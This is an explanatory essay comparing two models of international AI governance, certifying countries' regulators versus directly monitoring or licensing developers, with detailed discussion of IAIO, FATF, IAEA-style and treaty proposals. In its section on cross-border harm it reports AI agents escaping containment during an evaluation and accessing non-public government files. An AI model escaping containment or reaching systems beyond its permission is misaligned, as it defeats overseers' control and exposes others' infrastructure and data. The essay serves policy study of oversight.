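# Certifying Countries or Monitoring Developers: Two Models for International AI Governance

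## What is the difference between certifying countries and monitoring firms?

International AI governance covers the rules and institutions through which countries jointly manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed international bodies with some power to check that AI development is safe. The proposals differ on whether such a body should check that countries regulate their AI developers properly or check directly that developers are following the rules.

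Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a country's laws and regulators meet an agreed standard, but does not judge individual firms. Under firm-level monitoring, an international body checks AI developers or data centres itself, through reports, audits, inspections or licences. A developer is a firm or laboratory that trains frontier AI models. Frontier AI means general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks to public safety. A developer's home state is the country with legal authority over it, and the domestic regulator is the authority that applies the rules to developers there.

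Other industries already use both approaches. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and leaves oversight of the airlines themselves to those governments. In forestry, certifiers working under the Forest Stewardship Council audit logging firms and their projects. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) uses these two industries to distinguish the two models and recommends the aviation model for AI.

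### Who does which job

Either kind of regime must set standards, monitor compliance, and enforce the standards against violators.

| Job | Jurisdictional certification | Firm-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The international body agrees minimum standards, and each country writes them into its own law | The international body agrees standards that apply directly to developers and data centres |
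| Monitoring | The domestic regulator checks developers, and the international body checks the country | The international body checks developers and data centres |
| Enforcing | The domestic regulator penalises developers, and other countries restrict AI trade with an uncertified country | The international body restricts the developer's work or refers the case to governments |

Most of the difference lies in the middle row. A certifying body learns about a developer's conduct mainly through the domestic regulator, so it can judge the country correctly and still miss a single firm that cheats. It can also be misled by paper compliance, meaning laws that exist but that nobody applies effectively. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, tries to guard against this by assessing both whether countries have the laws and whether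 authorities carry them out. A firm-level body would have a better chance of catching a firm that cheats, but it needs access to offices and data centres, which the host state can refuse.

A standard is a written requirement that outsiders can use to check conduct, such as a duty to test every large model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A licence is permission that a firm needs before it may do something, and the licensing authority can revoke it. In an audit, the auditor compares an organisation's records and practices with a standard. The organisation may be a company or, as in aviation, a government department. In an inspection, inspectors go further and enter the site or open up the system to check whether the owner's declarations are true.

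Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, ranked the options by intrusiveness. Self-reporting, which countries do under the Paris climate agreement, is the least intrusive. Checks on countries like those of ICAO and FATF come next, followed by the detection and inspection of large data centres. They warned that more intrusive monitoring may be harder to get agreement on. But the scale conflates whom the body checks with how closely it checks them. A developer that sends a yearly form to an international office is under firm-level monitoring, yet this is much less intrusive than a thorough audit of a national regulator.

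### Why countries do not simply regulate alone

A government can regulate the developers in its own country, but models spread easily across borders. Developers sell access over the internet, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so many people may be able to run a system that only a few firms could build. A model is also a set of digital files, which a thief can copy exactly. Ho and colleagues point out that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because the dangerous model may come from another country.

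Harm crosses borders too. Trager and colleagues give the example of a chemical or biological agent designed with AI in one place and released far away. The cases that occurred in 2026 were milder. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme; a government review found that it had accessed no sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened in testing, so an Australian law about which AI products firms may sell in Australia would not have applied to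 systems that were not yet on sale.

The other worry is competition. A firm that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that doesn't, and a government may fear the same for its whole industry. If each government loosens its rules to help its own firms, they all end up with weaker rules than they wanted. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how President Trump, in one of his first acts in office, rescinded an order that had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. Six months later, the White House released an action plan titled "Winning the Race". One reversal after a change of government is weak evidence that competition generally loosens rules. Arbel and Tokson think the race with China is an illusion, but a government that believes in it may still weaken its rules.

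The leading country could arguably act alone anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work closely. On that estimate, a slowdown in the United States would also leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy, and the United States might not need an agreement with China before it regulates. The estimate concerns untested scenarios. Even if it is right, it helps only the leading country, and a country in Australia's position would still depend on how well another country's regulator does its work.

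Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, also noted that differing domestic rules tend to conflict, which creates difficulties for anyone subject to more than one set, and that lawmakers have limited ability and willingness to control the effects of their decisions abroad. Developers have a commercial reason to favor coordination, since tailoring a product to each market costs money. Trager and colleagues want partial coordination, with common minimum standards for risks that all states share, above all threats to public safety, and questions such as privacy left to national policy.

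These arguments support an international check of some kind, but they do not settle whether it should fall on countries or on firms.

### How the choice arose in 2023

Before 2023, the discussion was mostly about forums and standards. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization for discussion and standard setting, and by 2020 they accepted that an existing body might do the job just as well. The question of whether to check countries or firms developed over about three months in 2023.

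In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material and facilities. They proposed a strong form of firm-level monitoring, in which any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into practice. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits of this kind.

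In July Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four institutions that the world might build: a commission to establish expert consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Only the governance organisation would do any checking, and Ho and colleagues left open whether it should check countries or data centres. They noted that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult.

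On 25 August, Trager and eleven colleagues, three of the twelve having also worked on the July survey, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and explicitly not firms or AI projects. Countries that failed certification would face trade restrictions. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack wrote that a country could fail because its regulations were too lax or because it did not enforce them. They thought that a few major players could start the scheme and that the trade restrictions would draw in the rest.

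No government set up either kind of body in the following months. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, judged that the search for a single institution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular governance dialogue. Their work is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), not to certify countries or monitor developers.

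The incidents of 2026 revived the question. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree by the next year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). In December Trager (2026) restated the case for certifying countries without sending international inspectors into firms, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. This time he added that the body could receive data from the companies that supply computing power and, by agreement, from leading developers, which brings his design somewhat closer to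 monitoring firms.

### Two claims in favour of domestic regulators

The 2023 proposal's case for domestic regulators rests largely on two claims. One concerns proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors through leakage, theft, sale or open release. Leakage here means the escape of model weights, methods or trade secrets through monitoring itself. An inspector who examines a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety will probably learn something about how its systems work. Trager and colleagues argue that a state with frontier laboratories will worry less if that inspector works for its own regulator.

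They also claim that a domestic regulator deals with local firms and can act on a violation quickly, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, a process they describe as highly politicised.

Both claims rest on analogy and argument, because in 2023 nobody had run an international regime of either type for AI. The claim about secrets depends on domestic regulators guarding them better than an international one would, but according to the proposal itself, some countries' cybersecurity is too weak for the task. The claim about speed compares domestic regulators only with an international body that must wait for the Security Council. An international licensing authority that could suspend licences itself would avoid that delay, though states would first have to grant it that power.

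### The limit to civilian AI

Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except systems that a state has built under its direct control for sensitive work such as defence and intelligence. They had three reasons. First, private firms led the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the United States government invested an estimated $3 billion. Second, civilian rules looked feasible because every leading AI state was already discussing domestic regulation. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They still hoped for some effect on military AI, because armed forces rely on civilian technology and supply chains, and because methods of monitoring firms might later work for armies.

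Limiting certification to civilian AI leaves out the systems over which states compete hardest. It also gives governments a possible way out, since moving a project under military authority would remove it from the certified regime. The boundary between civilian and military AI is unclear too. The formal definition depends on who builds a system and for what purpose, but elsewhere the same authors say that the distinction depends on where people apply it. A commercial model that an army later adopts is civilian on the first test and military on the second. In their view, a nuclear-style agency for AI would cover both uses, so the two models as usually proposed differ in scope as well as in whom they check.

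### An invented case

Suppose a developer with its headquarters and staff in country A plans to train a new model on chips rented from a data centre in country B. Training will take 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). Trager and colleagues suggested, as an illustration, that countries might require licences for models above 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 suitable chips. The planned run would use 100 times as much computation as the threshold for models.

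The developer is based in Country A. Country B has authority over the compute provider, the firm that runs the data centre and rents out its chips. During training, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are stored on machines in B, while the people who understand the model work in A.

Under jurisdictional certification, country A's regulator examines the developer, country B's regulator examines the data centre, and the international body examines the two regulators. Under firm-level monitoring, the international body examines the developer and the data centre itself, and needs both governments to let its staff in. Suppose the developer tells the authorities in A that a training run was half its true size. Detecting this would require comparing the declared figure with the data centre's records in B. Under certification, the two regulators would have to share that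 information, while under firm-level monitoring the international body could already have both figures.

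## How would an international body certify countries?

Under the design that Trager and colleagues published in 2023, states agree on minimum standards for AI development, and each state writes them into its own law. The IAIO, their proposed certifying body, then assesses whether the law meets the standards and whether the state can enforce it, and certifies the country or refuses. The participating states restrict AI trade with any country that lacks a certificate.

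The scheme assumes that countries have regulators to assess. Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to begin licensing developers and making them liable for harm in the coming years. In the summer of 2026, the United States had several proposals but no federal licensing regime for frontier AI that an IAIO could assess. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government could soon converge on something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes designs that company chiefs published that summer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory third-party tests for every model above a compute threshold, with legal authority to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the FINRA model.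 Amodei's plan resembles the licence for large models that Trager and colleagues had sketched three years earlier, except that it is purely domestic.

### Agreeing on the standards

The IAIO would work with national regulators to set standards for data centres, AI firms and the countries themselves. A standard for firms might require a safety test before release. The matching standard for countries would require a law that makes the test compulsory and a regulator able to tell whether a firm has done it properly. Countries could choose their own legal arrangements as long as they met the minimum standard.

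Trager and colleagues expect a few major players to found the organisation. Regulators in the leading states would then share their methods with other countries and exchange technical experts, so those countries could build similar agencies.

Trager and colleagues propose that governments use a global summit to launch the process and agree on the structure of the regime within six months, leaving the detailed standards for later. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, in about a month in 1944. That is a rather optimistic precedent because, as they also say, the great powers' interests largely coincide in aviation but diverge in AI, and negotiations between countries with divergent interests often take much longer.

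### The three licences

The 2023 report sketches one set of standards in detail. Each certified country would have to run three kinds of licence at home.

| Licence | Example threshold | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP of training | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the model's risks evaluated; protect the released model against copying and forbidden modification |
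| AI firm | Training above a set amount of compute, with no figure given | Show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document its past compliance |
| Data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for every such chip it buys, keep strong cybersecurity, refuse unlicensed firms and projects, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes |

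The licences overlap deliberately. If a developer skipped the model licence, any licensed data centre would have to refuse to host the training. The regulator would also need the technical means to check that a project ran on the hardware named in the application. Either the developer or a third party could evaluate the model's risks, so a country could meet this version of the standard without any independent evaluation.

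Trager and colleagues want liability law alongside the licences. They note that in the United States it can be hard even to establish legal standing to sue over many of the harms AI might cause, so new statutes would have to set penalties for irresponsible development and release.

The example threshold of 10^24 FLOP was low even when it was chosen. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the threshold, to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For the largest models in 2026, the multiple is probably a hundred or more, though developers rarely publish the figure for their newest models. Legislators have since chosen higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. In 2026, a licence at 10^24 would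 cover many models well behind the frontier.

Raising the threshold in step with the largest models could let increasingly capable models fall below it, because developers need less computation to reach a given capability as algorithms improve. A model below the threshold in 2026 may be able to do what took far more computation in 2023. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold. They think regulators could estimate how quickly algorithms are improving from the computation developers used and their models' test scores, without seeing the algorithms.

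The thresholds for models and data centres also leave a gap, because a data centre just under the licensing line could train a licensable model in about a month without any duty to report the customer. An Nvidia H100, the chip developers were buying in 2023, can realistically sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP is harder to hide, because finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 such chips, spread over more than thirty unlicensed sites. Trager and colleagues foresaw this kind of splitting and suggest that regulators might define data centres by total computing speed instead of chip count, and take into account how close together the sites are and how fast their connections run.

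### Assessing the law and the capacity to enforce it

The body would assess both the country's statute, which is the easier part, and how well its system works in practice. For the second part, Trager and colleagues suggest measuring whether the system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as the FATF does with eleven outcomes for money laundering and terrorist financing. They don't list equivalent outcomes for AI. One might be that the regulator knows about every large training run in the country, and another that unlicensed firms cannot rent large amounts of compute.

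To check whether a regulator enforces its rules, an assessor needs information from outside the regulator's own files, because those files won't include training runs the regulator missed. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. An assessor could then ask the regulator what a particular cluster of chips had been doing. This tracking is optional in the 2023 design, although it would help a lot in telling whether a country enforces its rules or only has them on paper.

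Countries would submit to assessment by the IAIO because they want to trade, so the IAIO would not need a treaty giving it legal powers over states. A certificate's value would depend on the value of the trade that requires it.

### The import rule and the export rule

Under conditional market access, participating states would allow the import or sale of AI products only if the supply chain runs entirely through certified countries. They would also bar ordinary goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries.

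The rule would be very hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell from looking at a pump whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Legal and illegal timber also look alike, so auditors track the wood from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues think marking techniques could allow similar tracking of digital products, but they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The rule would probably work best for AI services sold under the developer's own name, because a government would at least know which company to ask.

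Trager and colleagues also argue that the restrictions are compatible with world trade law, if that law applies to AI at all. The main trade agreements allow countries to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A restriction may still have to pass a necessity test at the World Trade Organization. Judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to pass if they reduce the risk effectively, and think that agreed international standards would help.

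The question about milder alternatives looks the most difficult. A country without a certificate could argue that its trading partners should test each product instead of banning everything from its territory. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay with a similar proposal, in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr urge countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Their condition applies to the company, so a careful developer in a badly regulated country could still sell its products, which it could not do under the IAIO however safe they were.

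The export rule covers what developers need to build AI, above all specialised chips. A country would need a certificate to receive them, but exporting states might still refuse for other reasons. Trager and colleagues compare the rule with the existing export control groups for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Members of these groups tell one another about sensitive exports and promise not to undercut each other, so a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another.

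The United States already sorts countries in this way for chip exports, though by a different criterion. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that from mid-November 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Washington had listed Singapore and its three neighbours as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips ending up in China. By early December, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had said his government could help the United States check companies in Singapore.

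This suggests that a small trading country will respond quickly when its chip supply is in question. But the Commerce Department was asking where the chips go, and a government can answer that without regulating AI safety. The department could also act alone, whereas the IAIO's verdicts would depend on many exporters following them. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said a government also needs to know "who can use it from the other side of the world". An export rule that covers only the physical chips would let a developer in an uncertified country rent chips located in a certified one.

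### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Countries usually lose something by punishing a violator. A country that stops buying AI from the violator may have to pay more elsewhere, and one that stops selling it chips loses the revenue. Everyone benefits when violators are deterred, so each member would like the others to do the punishing, which is the free-rider problem.

Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. After some lead time, a country would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law to be certified. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Restrictions would then follow automatically when a country lost its certificate, without members having to act together to impose them. Members who wanted to spare that country would have to act together to change the international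 rules.

The reversal works only if the IAIO withdraws certificates from members that fail to enforce the standards. That may mean acting against a large and friendly country, and the other members may again prefer not to. Part of the free-rider problem therefore moves from national governments to the organisation's board. Still, getting one decision from a board is probably easier than getting separate decisions from dozens of governments.

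Trager and colleagues support trade enforcement by citing a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. But states may accept trade penalties mainly in agreements they already intend to keep, so the study does not establish how much the penalties themselves contributed.

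The clause would also make the agreement harder to launch, because the founding states would need more political will than for a version that only asked members to restrict trade. However, their leaders could more credibly tell voters that the agreement was serious. Trager and colleagues also admit that if a key state left, others could follow, and the agreement would then fall back to the weaker version, if it survived at all.

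Suppose, for example, that a member country sells 60 per cent of its AI exports to one large market and 40 per cent to the other members. The large market then leaves the agreement and loses its certificate. To keep its own certificate, the exporting country must stop selling to that market and lose 60 per cent of its exports. If it leaves too, it loses only the 40 per cent it sells to members. Judging by sales alone, it would leave. That would shrink the certified market for the next country, which would then face a similar choice. Under the weaker version, the exporting country could have kept its certificate and continued selling to both sides. The clause therefore deters small members from leaving, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the largest ones. The section on powerful countries discusses what pressure can do to a great power.

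### The board and the United Nations

The board would need the trust of countries with very different stakes. Trager and colleagues want it to include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical experts and civil society. They think powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence. Those states could get it through weighted votes, permanent seats or decisions by consensus, which in practice also favours the powerful.

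Trager and colleagues see a possible model in the IAEA, whose outgoing board guarantees seats to the ten countries it judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let the membership change as countries advanced or fell behind. However, the most advanced countries are also the ones whose regulators matter most, so they would help decide whether to certify themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest that the certification staff could serve limited terms, with regional quotas, but they would let the governing body elect the staff.

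Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, as ICAO does. The five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. But they are rivals in AI, and some may see the IAIO as a chance to learn about each other's developers. The alternatives are an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organisations. ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, has worked effectively, but some governments complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Trager and colleagues seem to lean towards an independent non-profit, since their outline of the regime describes the IAIO as one.

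Existing AI bodies show how hard it is to combine wide membership with real obligations. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that all 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics but have applied it unevenly. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 member countries. To join, a country must endorse principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), even if it had no say in writing them. Countries would complain more strongly about having no say in an IAIO founded by a few leading states, because it would enforce its rules with trade penalties.

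Countries outside the IAIO might also have another organization to join. In July 2026, China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, to help developing countries innovate and use AI. It does not certify anyone, but if its members came to trade chips and models mainly with each other, losing an IAIO certificate would hurt them less.

### The 2026 version

In a 3 December essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) is more pessimistic about diplomacy. He sees little hope, for now, that the United States and China will agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He proposes a standard-setting body, which he says governments could build within months.

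Governments could create the body without a treaty, through a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting, as the G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. This settles, at least for the founding, a question that the 2023 report left open. A declaration is quicker than a treaty because parliaments do not have to ratify it. But a later government can abandon it more easily, and the trade restrictions would still need a basis in each country's law.

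The body would certify countries that meet its standards and publicly flag those that fall short. The model is again the FATF, which keeps a grey list and a more severe black list. In finance, much of the pressure comes from banks, which often withdraw from listed countries because they fear enormous fines and losing access to dollars. Chip makers and cloud companies might become similarly cautious about listed countries, but only if governments punished them for careless sales; otherwise, being listed would mostly just embarrass a country.

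Trager's examples of standards also reflect developments since 2023, when the detailed example was a set of licences with compute thresholds. Under the newer examples, the body could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and could require developers to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. It could also require that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with minimal human involvement, take place only under strict supervision and in a form that people can stop. A regulator cannot check compliance with a rule on recursive self-improvement by counting chips, because compliance depends on what happens inside a developer.

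Trager argues that international inspectors are unnecessary because laws are public, so the body could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without sending anyone to California. Reading the law would show what companies must do, but little about whether they report the incidents or whether anyone reads the reports. For evidence of that, the body would rely on the data from compute providers and leading developers.

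This is the largest departure from the 2023 design, which made chip tracking optional and had the IAIO examine a firm directly mainly when the firm's home state asked it to. Regular data from compute providers would let the international body notice a large training run that the domestic regulator had missed. It would also weaken the separation between the international body and the firms. How much would depend on the data, since a monthly total of chip hours reveals much less than a log of what each customer ran.

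Trager also names countries that could apply the export rule. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips; Germany, optical equipment; South Korea, memory; and Japan and Taiwan, chipmaking materials. Several countries without the leading developers thus control inputs that those developers need. The 2023 report referred more generally to specialised chips and other inputs. Trager thinks China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. He adds that members could reward compliance as well as punish non-compliance.

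### The invented case, from certificate to withdrawal

In the case from the previous section, a developer in country A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips it rents in country B. Suppose both countries have joined the IAIO and passed the three licensing laws. The assessors read A's statute, go through a sample of the regulator's files, and check whether the regulator has the staff and equipment to verify what developers tell it. They are satisfied and certify A, and later B.

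The developer needs two licences from country A's regulator, one for itself and one for the model. The data centre needs a licence from country B's regulator. In its application, the developer declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the true figure. The data centre reports the true figure to B's regulator, which forwards the report to A.

Nobody in A reads B's report. A new government has cut the regulator's budget, and the remaining staff approve the model based on the developer's own tests. At the next assessment, the IAIO compares A's licence files with B's reports and finds the mismatch, along with the fact that A's regulator has not checked any of its last ten declarations against outside records. It is up to A to punish the developer for the false declaration. The IAIO's complaint is that the regulator has stopped enforcing a law whose text still meets the standard.

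The IAIO gives Country A a deadline to fix its regulator. Country A misses the deadline and loses its certificate. The IAIO's founders would have to decide how long such a deadline should be and whether Country A could appeal, since the 2023 report does not address either question.

B now has to stop its data centre from renting chips to the developer, or risk losing its own certificate. Whether the developer can keep selling its model depends on which version of the import rule the members have adopted. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would ban products whose supply chains involve any uncertified country, which would block the model because the developer is in A. But their list of what states must do requires only that the AI was trained in a certified country. B is still certified, so the developer could keep selling the model it has already trained there. Developers in badly regulated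 countries would then have a good reason to train abroad.

Under the stricter wording, the other developers in A also lose their foreign customers, even if they declared everything honestly. This gives them good reason to press their government to restore the regulator's budget, and the restrictions depend on that pressure to work. But if A's home market is large, these developers may lose less by waiting, or by persuading B and the other members to lift the restrictions.

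## How would an international body monitor or license developers directly?

In the invented case, country B's regulator reported the true size of the training run, but nobody in country A read the report. An international body that supervised the developer itself could have compared the two figures during the training run. Its next steps would depend on the powers states had given it. People have used the phrase "an IAEA for AI" for anything from a reporting office to an authority that can forbid a training run, and these would require very different commitments from countries.

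### Four strengths of direct oversight

In the weakest form, developers report their large training runs to the body, stating, for example, how much computation they plan to use, where, and which safety tests they will do. The body sees only what developers report, though it can check this against compute providers' reports. It can demand missing reports and perhaps publicly name firms that don't respond. A state concedes little, since it only has to let its firms send commercial information to an international office and, if reporting is compulsory, pass a law requiring it.

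In audits by agreement, the developer or its home state invites auditors and agrees beforehand on what they may examine. Within that scope, the auditors can check a developer's report against its internal records, which is better than relying on the report alone. They can also report their findings and recommend changes. The state lets foreign auditors into a private company on terms it can renegotiate or withdraw, so a firm with something to hide can decline the next visit.

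With inspections by right, the state consents in advance and cannot lawfully refuse a particular visit. Inspectors may also be able to visit undeclared sites, in what arms control treaties call a challenge inspection. They can require the owner to open a room or produce a record, and a refusal is itself a violation. If they find a forbidden training run, they report it and wait for governments to act, unless the agreement also gives them the power to stop it. The state gives up control over when foreign officials enter private premises on its territory.

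The strongest form of direct oversight is an international licence. Before starting a training run above a set threshold, a developer must submit its plan to the international body and get approval. The body can refuse, attach conditions, or suspend the licence later. The state lets the body decide what its firms may build. It must also make unlicensed training an offence under its own law, because the body has no police or courts.

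A licensing system would still need the weaker forms of oversight, including inspections. Without inspectors, the licensing office would have to approve or reject training runs based on what the applicants said about them, and the developer in the hypothetical case gave a false account.

### The main proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor firms and their computing clusters. He contrasts it with the IAIO, which would certify jurisdictions, but he calls the difference a spectrum, and his own design has elements of both. Domestic regulators would still assess training runs and perhaps eventually approve them. A companion agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. The agency would also spread access to AI and its benefits,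 as the IAEA does with nuclear energy, which would give countries without developers a reason to join.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases. In the first three, national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, evaluate new models and then learn to share data and results, while governments agree common standards at a series of AI summits. Monitoring begins only in the fourth phase, and it is light at first. Staff check that companies have published the documents they promised, compare these with independent findings, and try out remote checks on chips. In the fifth phase, auditors enter data centres, mainly to check that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Belfield thinks institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He wrote in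 September 2024, four months before President Trump rescinded the American reporting order, so the agency would now have one fewer national regime to build on.

A much stricter design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers think that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are not overseen. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect is capped at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe these figures as guesses that negotiators would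 have to revise.

When a training run needs approval, the developer's country gives the treaty's technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China then check on site at the data centre that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training may begin. The technical body can then ask for saved copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if these show worrying capabilities. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

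An Executive Council oversees this system. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. A developer in a third country would therefore need the approval of two foreign powers for a fairly small training run, and its own government might have no seat on the council.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, suggests a simpler method called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, walk around the data centres, and question employees. The commentary argues that this access would be enough to enforce quite specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or a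 limit on how long an agent may work unsupervised.

The paper is less clear about what the inspectors could order. In one passage, they can see what a company's head of security sees but cannot operate the systems. In others, they can limit what agents do and block model releases. If inspectors could only observe, each government would make those decisions itself. The United States and China would probably find that easier to accept, but either could ignore the inspectors' findings.

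| Proposal | What the body or inspectors see | What they can order | What a state concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Published documents and test results at first; later chip-use data and audited data centres | Little directly; countries outside the regime lose access to advanced chips | Audits on its territory, introduced slowly |
| AI Frontiers | Messages, logs, code, chip use, sites and staff | Unclear: access is read-only, but some passages have inspectors restricting work | A rival's inspectors inside its leading companies |
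| Scher and colleagues | Training code and data, saved copies of models, and every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips | Refusal, changes or a pause | A ban on large training runs, and an American and Chinese veto over medium ones |

Belfield's agency would start with reports and move on to audits by agreement. Whole-lab inspection gives inspectors most of what a right to inspect would, but it depends on reciprocity, and the commentary considers what would happen if one country revoked access. Only the treaty from Scher and colleagues includes a true international licence. Scher and colleagues also want frontier development to stop, possibly for decades, while Belfield wants it to continue safely.

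### Finding the chips

Any of these bodies would need to know where the chips are before it could check how they are used, so the usual starting point is a register. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move those clusters into declared facilities. The list would include each chip's type, location and serial number, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body certified its destruction.

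To test the register, inspectors could compare the number of chips declared with the number sold. AI Frontiers would require the main chip producers to hand over their production and sales records for this purpose. This looks feasible now for new chips, since so few companies make them. Chips sold years ago are harder to trace because they may have changed hands several times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to begin early.

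A small error in the count can leave enough chips unmonitored for a large training run. Suppose producers have sold a million H100s, and countries declare 940,000 and certify the destruction of 10,000. The missing 50,000 are only 5 per cent of the total, but at the realistic speed used in the previous section, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. They would therefore use intelligence agencies, informants and challenge inspections to look for undeclared chips.

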